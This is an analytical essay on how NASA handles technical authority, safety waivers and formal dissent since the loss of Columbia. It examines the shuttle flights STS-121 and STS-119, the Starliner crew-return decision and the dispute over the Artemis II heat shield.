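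By 2007 NASA had settled on three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* present them as carrying out recommendation 7.5-1.

The redesign reasonably answers the objection about hardware and fits the simulation's finding that a small group of warrant holders could become a bottleneck. But it makes independence harder to maintain, because a centre's engineers work with the project's staff every day and its director presumably wants programmes to keep bringing work there. NASA faced the same choice as the Review Department between being well informed and being blunt, and it leaned towards being well informed.

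A later study by some of the same MIT researchers suggests that strong safety officials would not have slowed NASA down much. In *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) used interviews with 44 NASA employees to simulate the development of new spacecraft. In the simulation, giving safety staff more influence greatly improved safety but slightly raised costs and delayed completion. Enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 per cent but greatly reduced safety. The researchers write that they had expected the finding about influence, so it may partly reflect assumptions they built into the model.

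### A waiver for falling foam

Suppose the foam loss of October 2002 had happened under the rules NASA has adopted since. The shuttle's specification required that no debris come off the critical zone of the tank. The next launch is a month away, and the tank's engineers cannot redesign the foam ramp in time, so the tank project asks for a waiver. The request would go roughly as follows.

1. The project states which requirement it cannot meet, and sends the request to the authority that owns it. For requirements on safety and mission assurance, a standard issued by NASA sets out one process for the whole agency.
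2. If it is an engineering requirement, the programme's chief engineer consults the engineering director at the centre, so that the answer reflects the view of the engineers there and not just one person's.
3. The technical authorities involved settle any differences among themselves. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* require this before they give a programme binding direction.
4. One named person gives the answer. NASA's reasoning is that if nobody can identify the person responsible, nobody really is.
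5. If the answer is yes, foam may still hit the orbiter. Under NASA's *NPD 8700.1E*, a policy on safety and mission success, a technical decision that leaves such a risk needs the relevant authority's approval or agreement.
6. The project files the decision. For relief from the chief engineer's own requirements, Pellicciotti, in *Delegation Guidance for Office of Chief Engineer (OCE) Requirements*, asks for a record that others can retrieve and a prompt copy to the chief engineer.

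If the programme manager and the technical authority disagree, each can appeal through their own chain of command, up to the NASA administrator if necessary.

Independent approval might not have stopped the launch. Many engineers in 2002 also thought that foam was a maintenance problem, and an independent official who shared that belief could have signed the waiver in good conscience. But someone with no launch date to meet would have had to read the argument for flying and sign it. That argument was weak, and the chair of the Mission Management Team called it "lousy" when she looked up the reasoning that managers had accepted in October, after the foam strike on Columbia.

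The third step of the procedure can hide minority warnings. A programme manager needs one clear instruction, and could otherwise choose the more lenient official. But if the authorities settle their differences first, the manager may never learn that the engineers were divided. Israel's cabinet was in that position in October 1973. An engineer who loses the argument at this stage needs another way to be heard, and NASA has separate rules for that.

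Judging whether a programme is lowering its standards also requires reading the reasons for its waivers, not just counting them. For Constellation, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, NASA granted exceptions to whole documents at a time, including guidelines for limiting orbital debris and a safety review process for payloads on expendable rockets. Some of these exceptions may simply have removed rules written for a different kind of mission.

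### What NASA kept of the board's list

NASA kept the most important change, which stops programme managers from waiving technical safety requirements alone. The board's recommendation had applied to the shuttle, but NASA extended the idea well beyond it. The arrangement has lasted, and when NASA's senior councils discussed an internal review of it in April 2018, NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) still described the technical authorities as a key part of the agency's checks and balances.

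The board wanted one authority to own every technical standard for the shuttle. NASA instead divided the standards among three authorities and left the highest-level requirements with the headquarters directorates that run the missions, according to a directive quoted in NASA's *Traceability of SMARTS Requirements from Document*. Leaving those requirements with the directorates is defensible, since someone has to decide what a spacecraft is for, but a directorate that sets an ambitious goal can leave engineers little room for safety margins.

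NASA also weakened the authority's role in analysis. The board wanted it to own the hazard reports and carry out the integrated hazard analysis, but under the 2005 rules warrant holders had to make sure that such analyses were done. This matters because, in the simulation, an authority that depended on other people's analyses became less effective when the quality of those analyses fell.

The funding is harder to judge. The 2005 common pool was close to what the board had asked for, and NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a set of training slides, says the later authorities provide independent oversight. But the officials who hold the authority get most of their information from colleagues at the centres, and separating an official's salary from a programme does not separate those colleagues' salaries from it.

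The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is the least documented. NASA's 2005 rules gave warrant holders 18 duties, but this was not one of them, and Griffin did not mention it when he divided up the certifications in 2006. Yet a request for a waiver begins only when someone accepts that a requirement has not been met. The film reviewers and the managers were arguing about that kind of question in October 2002. If managers still make the final decision on it, they can treat a warning as routine maintenance before any technical authority receives a waiver request that it could refuse.

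## How one engineer's objection travels up through NASA

Anyone on a NASA project who thinks a decision is wrong can ask higher managers to overrule it. NASA set up a procedure for this after losing the shuttle Columbia and has called it formal dissent since 2020. The rules are in NPR 7120.5, NASA's requirements for managing space flight projects. NASA issued an interim version in December 2024 and extended it to 31 January 2026 while preparing a new edition.

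Under the interim version, a NASA team member has three choices about any decision. She can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The second choice presumably covers most disagreements, and must, because a project in which everyone appealed every decision would never finish. But nobody has to write down such a disagreement, so a warning can easily be lost at the second step of its path.

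NASA reserves the third choice for a substantive disagreement that the person thinks is important enough for higher managers to settle. NASA's early *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* warned staff that using the procedure "is a big deal".

### From the project to the Administrator

Suppose an engineer at Goddard Space Flight Center thinks her project has accepted an inadequate test. NASA's rules and a staff seminar, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), describe the steps her objection would go through.

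1. She tells a technical authority, who for an engineering matter may be the head of her branch or the project's lead systems engineer. This official tries to settle the matter within the project and warns the project manager that a formal dissent may be coming.
2. If that fails, she and the people she disagrees with write a document together. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, the likely consequences, and their recommendations. A representative of each view has to approve it.
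3. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an urgent case they can present it together orally and write it up afterwards.
4. The managers decide, record their decision, and give it to her and to everyone they notified. The decision becomes part of the project's record.
5. If she is unhappy with the decision or with how they reached it, she can appeal to the next level, and if necessary keep going up to the Administrator, the head of NASA.

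The joint document is the best part of this design. The engineers' doubts about Columbia's foam strike were nearly lost when a manager summarised them aloud, and a document that both sides must approve makes such a loss much less likely. It also avoids the one-sidedness that makes an Israeli ipcha paper easy to discount. But the engineer needs the cooperation of the people she is contradicting, who may well be her superiors.

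In 2020 a group of NASA officials proposed letting each centre make the final decision on its own staff's dissents. NASA (2020) rejected this because it would have ended the right to take a dissent up to the Administrator. Its leaders instead allowed a centre's director to ask for a faster hearing at headquarters.

The appeal path has since become shorter at the top in practice. The Administrator delegates technical authority to the associate administrator, who delegates it to the chief engineer and so on down to the centres, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*. In a 2026 reorganisation, the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became chief engineer (*NASA Announces Major Reorganization*). If the chief engineer rejected an engineer's objection, the next appeal would now go to the same person, and only the Administrator could review it afresh.

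### What NASA does not owe the dissenter

The dissenter has a right to a decision, but NASA's rules do not expressly entitle her to the reasons for it. The rules also set no deadline for the decision and do not require the project to wait for it. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that NASA usually puts a contested decision on hold, but that a manager may go ahead by accepting responsibility for the risk.

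The sixth step of the path is reopening a closed dissent when new evidence arrives, and no one is required to do that either. The engineer could presumably file again, but she might not be welcome. Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disagreement that distracts a project. One of the kinds they describe is when someone has filed a dissent, taken it as high as she thought adequate, and still disagrees with the level of risk after the decision. It is fair to want arguments to end, since a stubborn engineer could otherwise hold up a spacecraft for years. But staff who have learned to call continued disagreement "churn" may be slow to notice when the facts behind a decision have changed.

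NASA's insistence on data could also lead managers to dismiss reasonable dissents. The agency dropped the name "dissenting opinion" because it implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. Rodney Rocha wanted pictures of Columbia's wing because he lacked data, and a strict manager could use the newer rule to dismiss a request like his. NASA's guidance does accept a dissent with "a clear and sound rationale", so a good argument about missing evidence ought to qualify, but the dissenter still has to show why the evidence is needed.

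At a flight readiness review, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to fly. The review typically takes place about two weeks before a launch. Each team reports on its part of the mission and then declares itself "go" or "no-go", as Kohut and Cohen (2013) explain in *Getting to “Yes”*, an article in NASA's magazine. Engineers usually settle problems beforehand, so the vote is usually a unanimous "go".

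### Two "no-go" votes on STS-121

The review for the shuttle mission STS-121, in June 2006, took two days and ended without agreement. On the previous flight, the first since the loss of Columbia, a one-pound piece of foam had come off a wind deflector on the propellant tank. NASA removed the deflectors, and engineers turned to the ice-frost ramps, the foam covering 37 metal fittings that hold pipes and cables to the tank. They had found cracks beneath the ramps' foam and could not fully explain them. A new design failed in the wind tunnel, so managers decided to fly with the old ramps until they had a better design.

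The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, do catastrophic damage (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*).

A safety panel at Marshall Space Flight Center had a more basic objection, quoted in Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). The tank's builder was working to a debris limit of 0.08 pounds, which described what the manufacturing process could achieve. The panel believed the safe limit was nearer 0.004 pounds, so a tank could meet its requirements and still destroy a shuttle. It wanted NASA to rate the risk "probable/catastrophic", and a propulsion group from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable.

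NASA adopted the rating. Wayne Hale, by then the shuttle programme's manager, thought the risk was acceptable for a few flights but too serious for him to accept on his own authority, so he referred the decision to the agency's leaders. In the final poll, two board members, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor, were "no-go". Everyone else was "go", including the office at Marshall that managed the tank.

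Administrator Michael Griffin attended the review and decided to launch. In SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), he said that NASA's engineers and safety staff had a duty to say exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice". Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, added that the engineers had been divided.

Two of Griffin's three main reasons were the shuttle's record and its schedule. The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had never caused the loss of an orbiter. NASA had to retire the shuttle in 2010 and wanted about 16 more flights, mostly to finish the International Space Station. Griffin feared that a delay now would mean rushing later, perhaps with six launches in the last year.

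The third reason was the space station. If foam damaged the heat shield, the shuttle would still reach orbit, where the crew could inspect the damage. If they could not repair it, they could stay on the station, which could support them for about 82 days. A second shuttle, Atlantis, could reach them within about seven weeks of being called, and Russian Soyuz capsules might also help. Griffin therefore saw a risk to the orbiter and the programme, but not to the crew. He said he would move to shut down the programme if it lost another shuttle.

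This was a much better argument than the one from the record, but it had a gap, because Atlantis would have had the same ramps. If foam had crippled Discovery, NASA would have had strong new evidence that the ramps were dangerous just when it needed to launch Atlantis with them. O'Connor acknowledged that there would be no time to change the design and that deciding whether to send a rescue shuttle would need a big discussion.

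### Why they did not appeal

O'Connor and Scolese had nobody left to appeal to inside NASA. O'Connor explained that a dissent at the review would normally have led to another review at a higher level. But that higher level was Griffin, who had already heard the argument and formally accepted the risk.

In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), O'Connor and Scolese repeated that NASA should redesign the ramps first. But they agreed with the part of the Administrator's reasoning that mattered most to them, and did not think the foam threatened the crew's safe return. O'Connor thought the danger to the orbiter was only just in the unacceptable range, and that the Administrator had the right to accept it but the programme did not. He had voted "no-go" partly to make sure the decision went to the top.

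Each man wrote by hand on the certificate of flight readiness that he was "no-go" but did not object to the launch. This baffled reporters, and one asked Griffin to explain it so that a neighbour could understand. The two statements make more sense in light of NASA's three choices. The officials took the middle one, disagreeing but accepting the decision, and they put their disagreement in writing even though the rules do not require that for this choice. The habit seems worth copying because it let them say exactly how far their objection went and left a record that the board was not unanimous.

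They were in an unusually comfortable position, however, because they ran their own offices, had seats on the board, and were old friends of the man who overruled them. STS-121 shows that a warning could reach the Administrator and get a reasoned answer when two senior officials adopted it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to an engineer whose own branch head disagreed with her.

### What Discovery's safe return proves

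Discovery flew in July 2006 and brought its crew home safely. One would expect that outcome whether Griffin or the engineers were right.

Much of the dispute was about the word "probable". According to Harwood, the rating meant that ramp foam would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. Spaceflight Now had earlier given the period as the rest of the shuttle programme, about 17 flights, and Griffin argued as though this were the meaning. If "probable" means even odds and every flight carries the same risk, the shorter period implies a much higher risk per flight.

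| Period with even odds of a loss | Risk on each flight | Chance of 114 flights without a loss | Chance that the next flight is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flights | 0.7% | 45% | 99.3% |
| 17 flights | 4% | 1% | 96% |

Griffin was right that the record contradicted the rating on the second reading, but on the first it was hardly evidence against the rating, since a shuttle that dangerous would get through 114 flights nearly half the time. Assuming equal risk on every flight also makes the record look like stronger evidence than it was, because NASA had changed the tank over the years. The builder's own analysis of ramp losses used only the 11 flights with the latest type of tank.

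One more safe landing was very likely on either reading, so it could do little to show which was right. It could even do harm if managers simply counted it as a 115th success, as they had once counted flights that shed foam from the bipod ramp as successes.

The ramps' behavior was a better test. Before the flight, Gerstenmaier showed reporters pictures of earlier losses from the ramps. He said he expected similar losses and that new cameras might show when each piece came off. Large pieces would have counted against him even if they had missed the orbiter.

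The launch decision also depended on how important it was to NASA to avoid delay, which the outcome of a flight could not settle. Scolese and O'Connor could have been right that the ramps were too risky by NASA's own standard, and Griffin could also have been right that finishing the station justified the exception.

### The valve that delayed STS-119

During a shuttle launch in November 2008, one of the three valves that regulated pressure in the hydrogen tank malfunctioned, and another reduced its flow to compensate. After landing, an X-ray and an inspection showed that a fragment had broken off the valve's moving plug. Engineers feared that on another flight a fragment might puncture a hydrogen line, with possibly catastrophic results. NASA had only twelve valves fit to fly, and nobody had made new ones for years.

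The next mission, STS-119, was due to launch on 19 February 2009. At the flight readiness review on 3 February, engineers from Johnson Space Center told the board that they did not understand the flow around the valve well enough to say how likely another break was. They had no proof of danger but did not need any, because the people who wanted to launch had not shown that it was safe. The review led to new tests, and NASA postponed the launch by a few days.

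The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours. More than a hundred people discussed results that were still arriving, and one chart of safety margins had entries marked "TBD" (to be determined). Gene Grush was presenting test results when one of the test sites called him. He then had to tell the room that the site had fired particles of the wrong material at the pipes. The particles were softer than the real fragments, so the encouraging results no longer had a margin of safety.

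Gerstenmaier, who chaired the meeting, described what a delay would mean for the station and the shuttle schedule. Some people took this as useful context and a few as pressure to approve the flight. He then gave the groups forty minutes to confer before he polled them. The engineering and safety organisations and some centre directors said they did not have an adequate case for flying. Bergin (2009) reported in *STS-119* that the managers had not approved the case and had set no new launch date.

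The delay gave engineers time to find a better way to inspect the valves. Microscopes could reveal small cracks only if technicians first polished the plug, but polishing made the plug unfit to fly. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried an electrical probe that others had dismissed as too large, and it showed promise. Bryson and a team from Johnson turned it into a method that needed no polishing. Other work suggested that any crack too small for the probe to find would not grow to failure in a single flight. The third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery flew nine days later.

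The engineers had an easier case in 2009 than in 2006, though NASA may also have listened better. A few more weeks of tests could plausibly answer their question, whereas in 2006 NASA would have been waiting for a redesign that might introduce new faults. A ruptured hydrogen line could also have killed the crew during ascent, when the station could not have helped them.

Kohut and Cohen present the episode as proof that the review worked as intended. One would expect that view in NASA's magazine, but the details support it. The warning led to a check that changed the evidence, and the board reconsidered the question. The engineers did not need to file a formal dissent because the people who could stop the launch were in the room and agreed to stop it.

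### How often staff dissent, and whether they dare to

POGO found that NASA kept no central record of formal dissents, so nobody can say how many it receives. Part of the reason is that NASA tries to settle each one at the lowest possible level. Nigel Packham, who managed the flight safety office at Johnson, told POGO that at least two had reached the Administrator. He had helped with two cases that took between four and seven months, partly because it was hard to get people from different centres into the same room. That pace may be tolerable for a spacecraft still in design, but it is too slow for an objection raised during a flight like Columbia's last, which lasted 16 days.

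In June 2020 NASA told each centre to start keeping a list of its dissents, with the status of each and how far up it had gone. Somebody could answer the question by combining and publishing these lists. The dissent rules in the 2024 interim directive do not mention the lists.

There is just as little evidence on whether staff fear retaliation. NASA promises "no suppression or retribution", and an engineering directorate at Goddard reserves its highest award, which includes cash, for people who dissent to protect engineering integrity. But POGO found that the policy named no penalty for a manager who retaliates. NASA has surveyed staff about the procedure and, according to Packham, used the answers to simplify it and teach people they have a duty to speak up. POGO gives no figures from those surveys.

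NASA also has an older, anonymous channel for safety concerns, created after the Challenger accident. A contractor removes names and other identifying details before passing reports to safety officials. Staff had used the channel at least 808 times by 2020, or about 25 times a year. Formal dissent cannot be anonymous, because the dissenter has to write a document with her opponents.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power, publishes much more about its own dissent procedures. In a 2016 survey of people who had formally challenged a final decision, every respondent reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In 2013, three-quarters of those who responded about a separate procedure for objecting to a proposed decision said that using it had led to a worse performance rating. Both groups were small and were reporting their own perceptions,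 and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer. But in a 2015 agency-wide survey, a fifth of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

Between 2010 and 2018, the commission's staff used the procedure for proposed decisions about 15 times a year and the one for final decisions about three times a year. The first procedure is simpler, which may explain much of the difference, but managers also find it easier to change a proposed decision than a final one. It is unclear whether NASA staff can file an objection before a decision is final. POGO reports that they can, but Hyde and colleagues told Goddard's staff that a decision must already exist.

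In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees addressed a formal dissent directly to Sean Duffy, then the interim Administrator, in a public letter. According to Flying, they objected to "rapid and wasteful changes" that they said the White House had dictated, and complained that a climate of fear silenced staff. The signatories were self-selected and were disputing government policy, so the letter provides little evidence of how safe an engineer feels challenging a test result.

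## NASA's dissent channels in the Starliner and Artemis II decisions

Two recent spacecraft decisions are a better test of NASA's dissent channels than a public letter about budgets. In 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts could return from the International Space Station in a Boeing capsule with unreliable thrusters. In 2026 it sent four astronauts around the Moon with the same kind of heat shield that had lost pieces on the previous flight.

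### The thruster faults NASA accepted

In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the station, so that a fault in one company's capsule would not leave the agency without transport. NASA was buying a service at a fixed price and supervised the designs less closely than it had the shuttle's. SpaceX has flown crews since 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had trouble on both of its uncrewed test flights, as Aerospace America recounts. In 2019 a coding error made it waste so much fuel that it could not reach the station. In 2022 it reached the station, but three thrusters failed during the mission.

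NASA had reason to worry about the thrusters even before 2019, when tests showed that they might get hotter than engineers had qualified them for. It put a crew on the next flight anyway. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports the findings of NASA's investigators, who wrote that the agency had accepted the risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and had in effect misdescribed how serious it was. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that inquiries after the uncrewed flights had often stopped before finding even the direct cause, and that some had accepted the fault as an unexplained anomaly.

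The case for flying was that a test flight is meant to find faults, that the station would be safer with a second kind of capsule to serve it, and that Starliner had 28 of these thrusters and had docked in 2022 despite losing three. But spare thrusters help most when they fail independently. If heat was the cause, a manoeuvre that overheated one thruster could overheat its neighbours too, so the 2022 docking was weak evidence of how many would fail next time. Shuttle managers had similarly relied too much on past successes when they judged the risk from foam.

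Shortly before the crewed launch, engineers found another flaw, which dated from the early design. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), the propulsion system could not survive two separate failures during the burn to leave orbit, although NASA required it to. The schedule may help explain why nobody had dealt with such problems earlier. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. When a launch is close but keeps slipping, no single delay looks long enough for a thorough test.

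### Whether to bring the crew home in Starliner

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner on 5 June 2024 for an eight-day stay. As the capsule approached the station the next day, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of the five, and the capsule docked. The investigators praised the decision to keep trying, because backing away could have made the thruster problem worse.

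Ground tests then showed that heat could make a Teflon part swell and restrict the flow of propellant. NASA's engineers could not predict how much use the thrusters could take on the way home before that happened again. Boeing thought the capsule was safe enough and publicly stated its confidence on 2 August. Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, said that he and others at NASA had really wanted to bring the crew home on Starliner, and that until a week before the decision he had thought the answers might come in time.

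The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about the weeks in between. The team managing the mission published no agenda for its meetings, so people attended every one in case it decided the crew's return. Some felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Before the shuttle mission STS-119, the burden of proof had been on the people who wanted to fly, which helped the doubters. In 2024, one interviewee said, opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Another said there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams" (quoted in Roulette, 2026).

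NASA's formal dissent procedure is supposed to be that path. When reporters asked in mid-August about rumours of formal dissents, officials replied that NASA had not yet settled on a plan, so there was nothing to dissent from (The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024)). They were evidently using the stricter reading of the rules, which allows dissent only after a decision. NASA also said publicly that formal dissents should be presented and reconciled at the flight readiness review at the end. The procedure's joint document would have helped most in July, when the two sides were arguing over incomplete data, but on this reading nobody could demand one then.

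At the readiness review on 24 August, Bowersox polled twelve organisations and officials, listed in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024). They included the three technical authorities (engineering, safety and health), the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, the Starliner and station programmes, and four centre directors. All twelve agreed that Starliner should return empty and that Wilmore and Williams should wait for a SpaceX capsule. Wayne Hale, the former shuttle manager, said he was "a little surprised that the vote was unanimous".

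We cannot tell from a unanimous vote who had changed their mind, or whether the technical authorities had persuaded anyone. But the poll was an improvement on how NASA handled Columbia's last flight, when nobody at the decisive meeting asked whether any engineers disagreed. Three of the people polled in 2024 did not answer to the programme, and a manager who wanted to put the crew on Starliner would have had to overrule them openly.

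The capsule landed safely in New Mexico in early September. Two of the suspect thrusters ran hotter than expected, and a different type of thruster, on the crew module, failed. NASA officials said that a backup had prevented any loss of performance. The investigators later pointed out that a crew on board would have died if the backup had also failed. Both statements are true, and the safe landing does not settle the August argument.

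### A mishap that NASA did not declare

When something goes badly wrong, NASA can declare a mishap or, if no serious harm resulted, a "high-visibility close call". It declared a close call after Starliner's first flight, which carried no crew (NASA). In 2024, when Starliner carried two astronauts, NASA declared neither, and at first it let the programme that had bought Starliner investigate itself (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*). Isaacman later admitted that "concern for the Starliner program's reputation influenced that decision" (Foust).

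An unexpected loss of controlled flight qualifies as a Type A mishap, the worst category, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), and NASA had known about Starliner's since the day of the docking. This weakens a milder explanation, that the costs took time to add up. Damage or loss of more than $2 million also qualifies, and Isaacman eventually put the cost of Starliner's problems at about a hundred times that.

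The lack of a mishap declaration affected the argument over how to bring the crew home. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire, found that for a long period nobody was sure who owned the risk or who would make the decision. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation. Without one, many staff believed their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. Engineers who raised doubts were therefore obstacles to that task, even though raising doubts would have been part of their job in a mishap investigation.

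The people who reviewed the shuttle's launch film in October 2002 had faced the same problem with its foam. In 2024 NASA had independent technical authorities, but it could still delay an independent investigation by describing what had happened in milder terms.

NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025. When Isaacman released its report a year later, he declared a Type A mishap. Type A also covers a recent wheels-up landing by a research aircraft in which nobody was hurt, so it is misleading to compare Starliner with Challenger and Columbia because of the label, as some news outlets did.

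The investigators found that staff saw the leaders of Boeing and of NASA's programme as too willing to take risks and "dismissive of dissenting views". Teams outside the programme felt shut out of important decisions, while those inside it felt overwhelmed by the outside teams' advice. Interviewees described these feelings after they knew how the mission had ended. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, had said in September 2024 that there was some tension but that it was not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". He and the interviewees may have been describing different meetings, since they placed much of the hostility early in the mission. Criticising the old leadership would have been easy for Isaacman, who was not in charge in 2024 and had twice flown to space with Boeing's rival, but the investigators had finished their report before he took office.

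The report identifies three root causes, none of them technical. NASA had been too hands-off to learn what it needed to know about the capsule, Boeing had not integrated the design properly, and the programme accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers. The investigators also found that NASA officials feared Boeing might leave the programme and were reluctant to challenge the company's interpretations. The post-Columbia reforms separated engineers from a NASA manager's budget and schedule, but gave little protection against dependence on a contractor. A technical authority can refuse a waiver only if it knows that the hardware fails a requirement, and in this case Boeing held much of that knowledge.

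Starliner still has no date for its next flight. An uncrewed cargo mission might be as much as a year away, based on a June 2026 safety panel meeting reported in Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*.

### Why Orion's heat shield lost pieces

Orion is the capsule NASA uses for its Artemis missions to the Moon. Its base is covered with 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to carry heat away by gradually charring and wearing off. When Orion returned from the uncrewed Artemis I mission in December 2022, engineers found that chunks of char had broken off in more than a hundred places, some over an inch deep. NASA said the loss had not endangered the spacecraft, but the agency had not predicted it.

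NASA explained the damage in December 2024. Orion had made a skip entry, in which a capsule dips into the atmosphere and rises again before its final descent. Between the dips, heat built up inside the Avcoat and produced gas. The material was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure cracked it and pieces came away. Ground tests before the flight had missed this because they heated the material more strongly, which quickly forms a porous char that lets the gas escape. In The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024), Amit Kshatriya, who then ran the Moon programme, said, "There was a lot of little links in the error chain."

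NASA kept the Artemis II heat shield as it was and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere. A flight director said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that the new entry would be more gradual, with a less pronounced skip. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, expected some char loss, "but not to the magnitude we saw in Artemis I". His forecast could prove wrong even if the crew came home safely.

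### Charles Camarda's objection

Charles Camarda was a NASA research scientist for two decades before becoming an astronaut, and he flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident. He considered the Artemis I heat shield a failure. Before Artemis II, he told reporters that he had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen. He said they could have solved the problem long ago but "keep kicking the can down the road" (AccuWeather).

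The critics' best argument was that NASA was relying on ground tests again after a flight had shown its earlier ones to be wrong. NASA used new ground tests to explain the damage to the heat shield and justify a new reentry path, and proposed to try both for the first time with people on board. Pope, another critic, complained to Scientific American that NASA had neither changed the shield's material nor flown it again without a crew. He thought the mission would probably succeed but put the risk of a heat-shield failure between one in five and one in fifty.

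NASA had also made it hard for outsiders to check its reasoning. SpaceNews reported that, two years after the flight, the agency had released few specifics about its investigation, and the only pictures of the damaged shield had come from its inspector general.

NASA's best answer drew on more than its explanation of the cracks. Artemis I had come home intact despite losing far more char than NASA expected Artemis II to lose on its new path, and an independent team had reviewed the investigation. Engineers had also tested, in case they were wrong, what would happen if large pieces of Avcoat came off completely and exposed the structure underneath to the heat. They concluded that the structure would hold long enough to protect the crew. Another uncrewed flight would have reduced the uncertainty, but would have delayed the mission again and used up a rocket and capsule.

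Isaacman brought the two sides together on 8 January 2026, three weeks after taking office. He invited two reporters to watch, which few administrators have done when critics question their engineers. According to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, by one of those reporters, NASA's engineers and the chair of the independent review met a few outside experts, including Camarda and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with concerns.

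Camarda remembers the meeting differently. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he writes that he was not allowed to present his own case and that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision to fly with a crew final. Camarda had expected a technical discussion but found "a meeting intended to show NASA's transparency". The accounts are compatible, since NASA could share its evidence generously without asking for advice.

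As a former employee, Camarda had no right to a formal dissent, so NASA did not owe him a decision or an appeal. An engineer still at NASA did have that right, but Isaacman called the matter final before the flight readiness review, where NASA reconciles formal dissents. If she appealed above the chief engineer, her appeal would go next to Kshatriya, by then the associate administrator, who had helped present the explanation she was disputing.

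### What the flight proved

Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026 with its crew safe (NASA's *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown* (2026)). One safe landing is weak evidence of how risky the flight was. Suppose that before the flight someone thought the risk of failure was equally likely to be one in five or one in a thousand. After the landing, she should still give the one-in-five estimate a 44 per cent chance of being right. If her higher estimate had been one in fifty, the landing would hardly have changed her mind.

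The shield's condition was much better evidence. In October 2026, after a detailed inspection, NASA (2026) announced that the shield had performed as expected. It counted nine places with char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and said tests were continuing (EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026)). In an early assessment, NASA had also found the results consistent with the ground tests that followed Artemis I (NASA (2026)), which were the tests the critics had most reason to doubt.

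Counting damaged places is a crude measure, because one deep hole could matter more than several shallow ones. A gentler entry might also have reduced the damage even if NASA's explanation was partly wrong. But Hu's forecast could easily have failed, and it came true. That weakens the case that NASA did not understand its heat shield, at least for this entry path.

Camarda may still have been right that NASA took a bigger risk than it needed to, since it only learned that its forecast was good by flying the crew. His complaint about how NASA listened also doesn't depend on the condition of the heat shield. If the inspectors had found a hundred holes again, the 8 January meeting would look much worse, even though NASA would have run it the same way.

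### Fewer engineers and an anonymous dissent

NASA made these decisions while losing many of the people who might object to them. In its 2025 report, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the safety panel found that staff had left "at a rate not seen in years" after budget cuts, paid early retirements and hiring freezes. The panel projected about 15,000 employees by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960. These losses could weaken technical authority even if its rules stay the same, as understaffing did in the MIT simulations.

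Some employees had made the same argument in July 2025 in the Voyager Declaration, the public letter that called itself a formal dissent. NNPA's *"Voyager Declaration" Warns NASA Missions at Risk from Budget Ax* quotes its warning of a "dangerous turn away from the lessons learned following the Columbia disaster". One of the signatories' main concerns was that technical authority was being weakened. In Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, they say they wrote directly to Sean Duffy, then the interim administrator, because he was the last step in the chain of technical authority and their complaints concerned the whole agency, not one project.

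The letter was an ingenious use of NASA's dissent rules, but it fit them awkwardly because formal dissent cannot be anonymous and 156 of the 287 signatories were, according to Scientific American (2025). They had some reason for caution, since the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had put on leave more than 100 people who signed a similar letter, though the director of the National Institutes of Health had promised to foster respectful dissent. NASA's press secretary replied that the agency had designed its reductions to protect safety-critical roles and would never compromise on safety. This was a statement to the press rather than the recorded decision that NASA's rules guarantee a dissenter.

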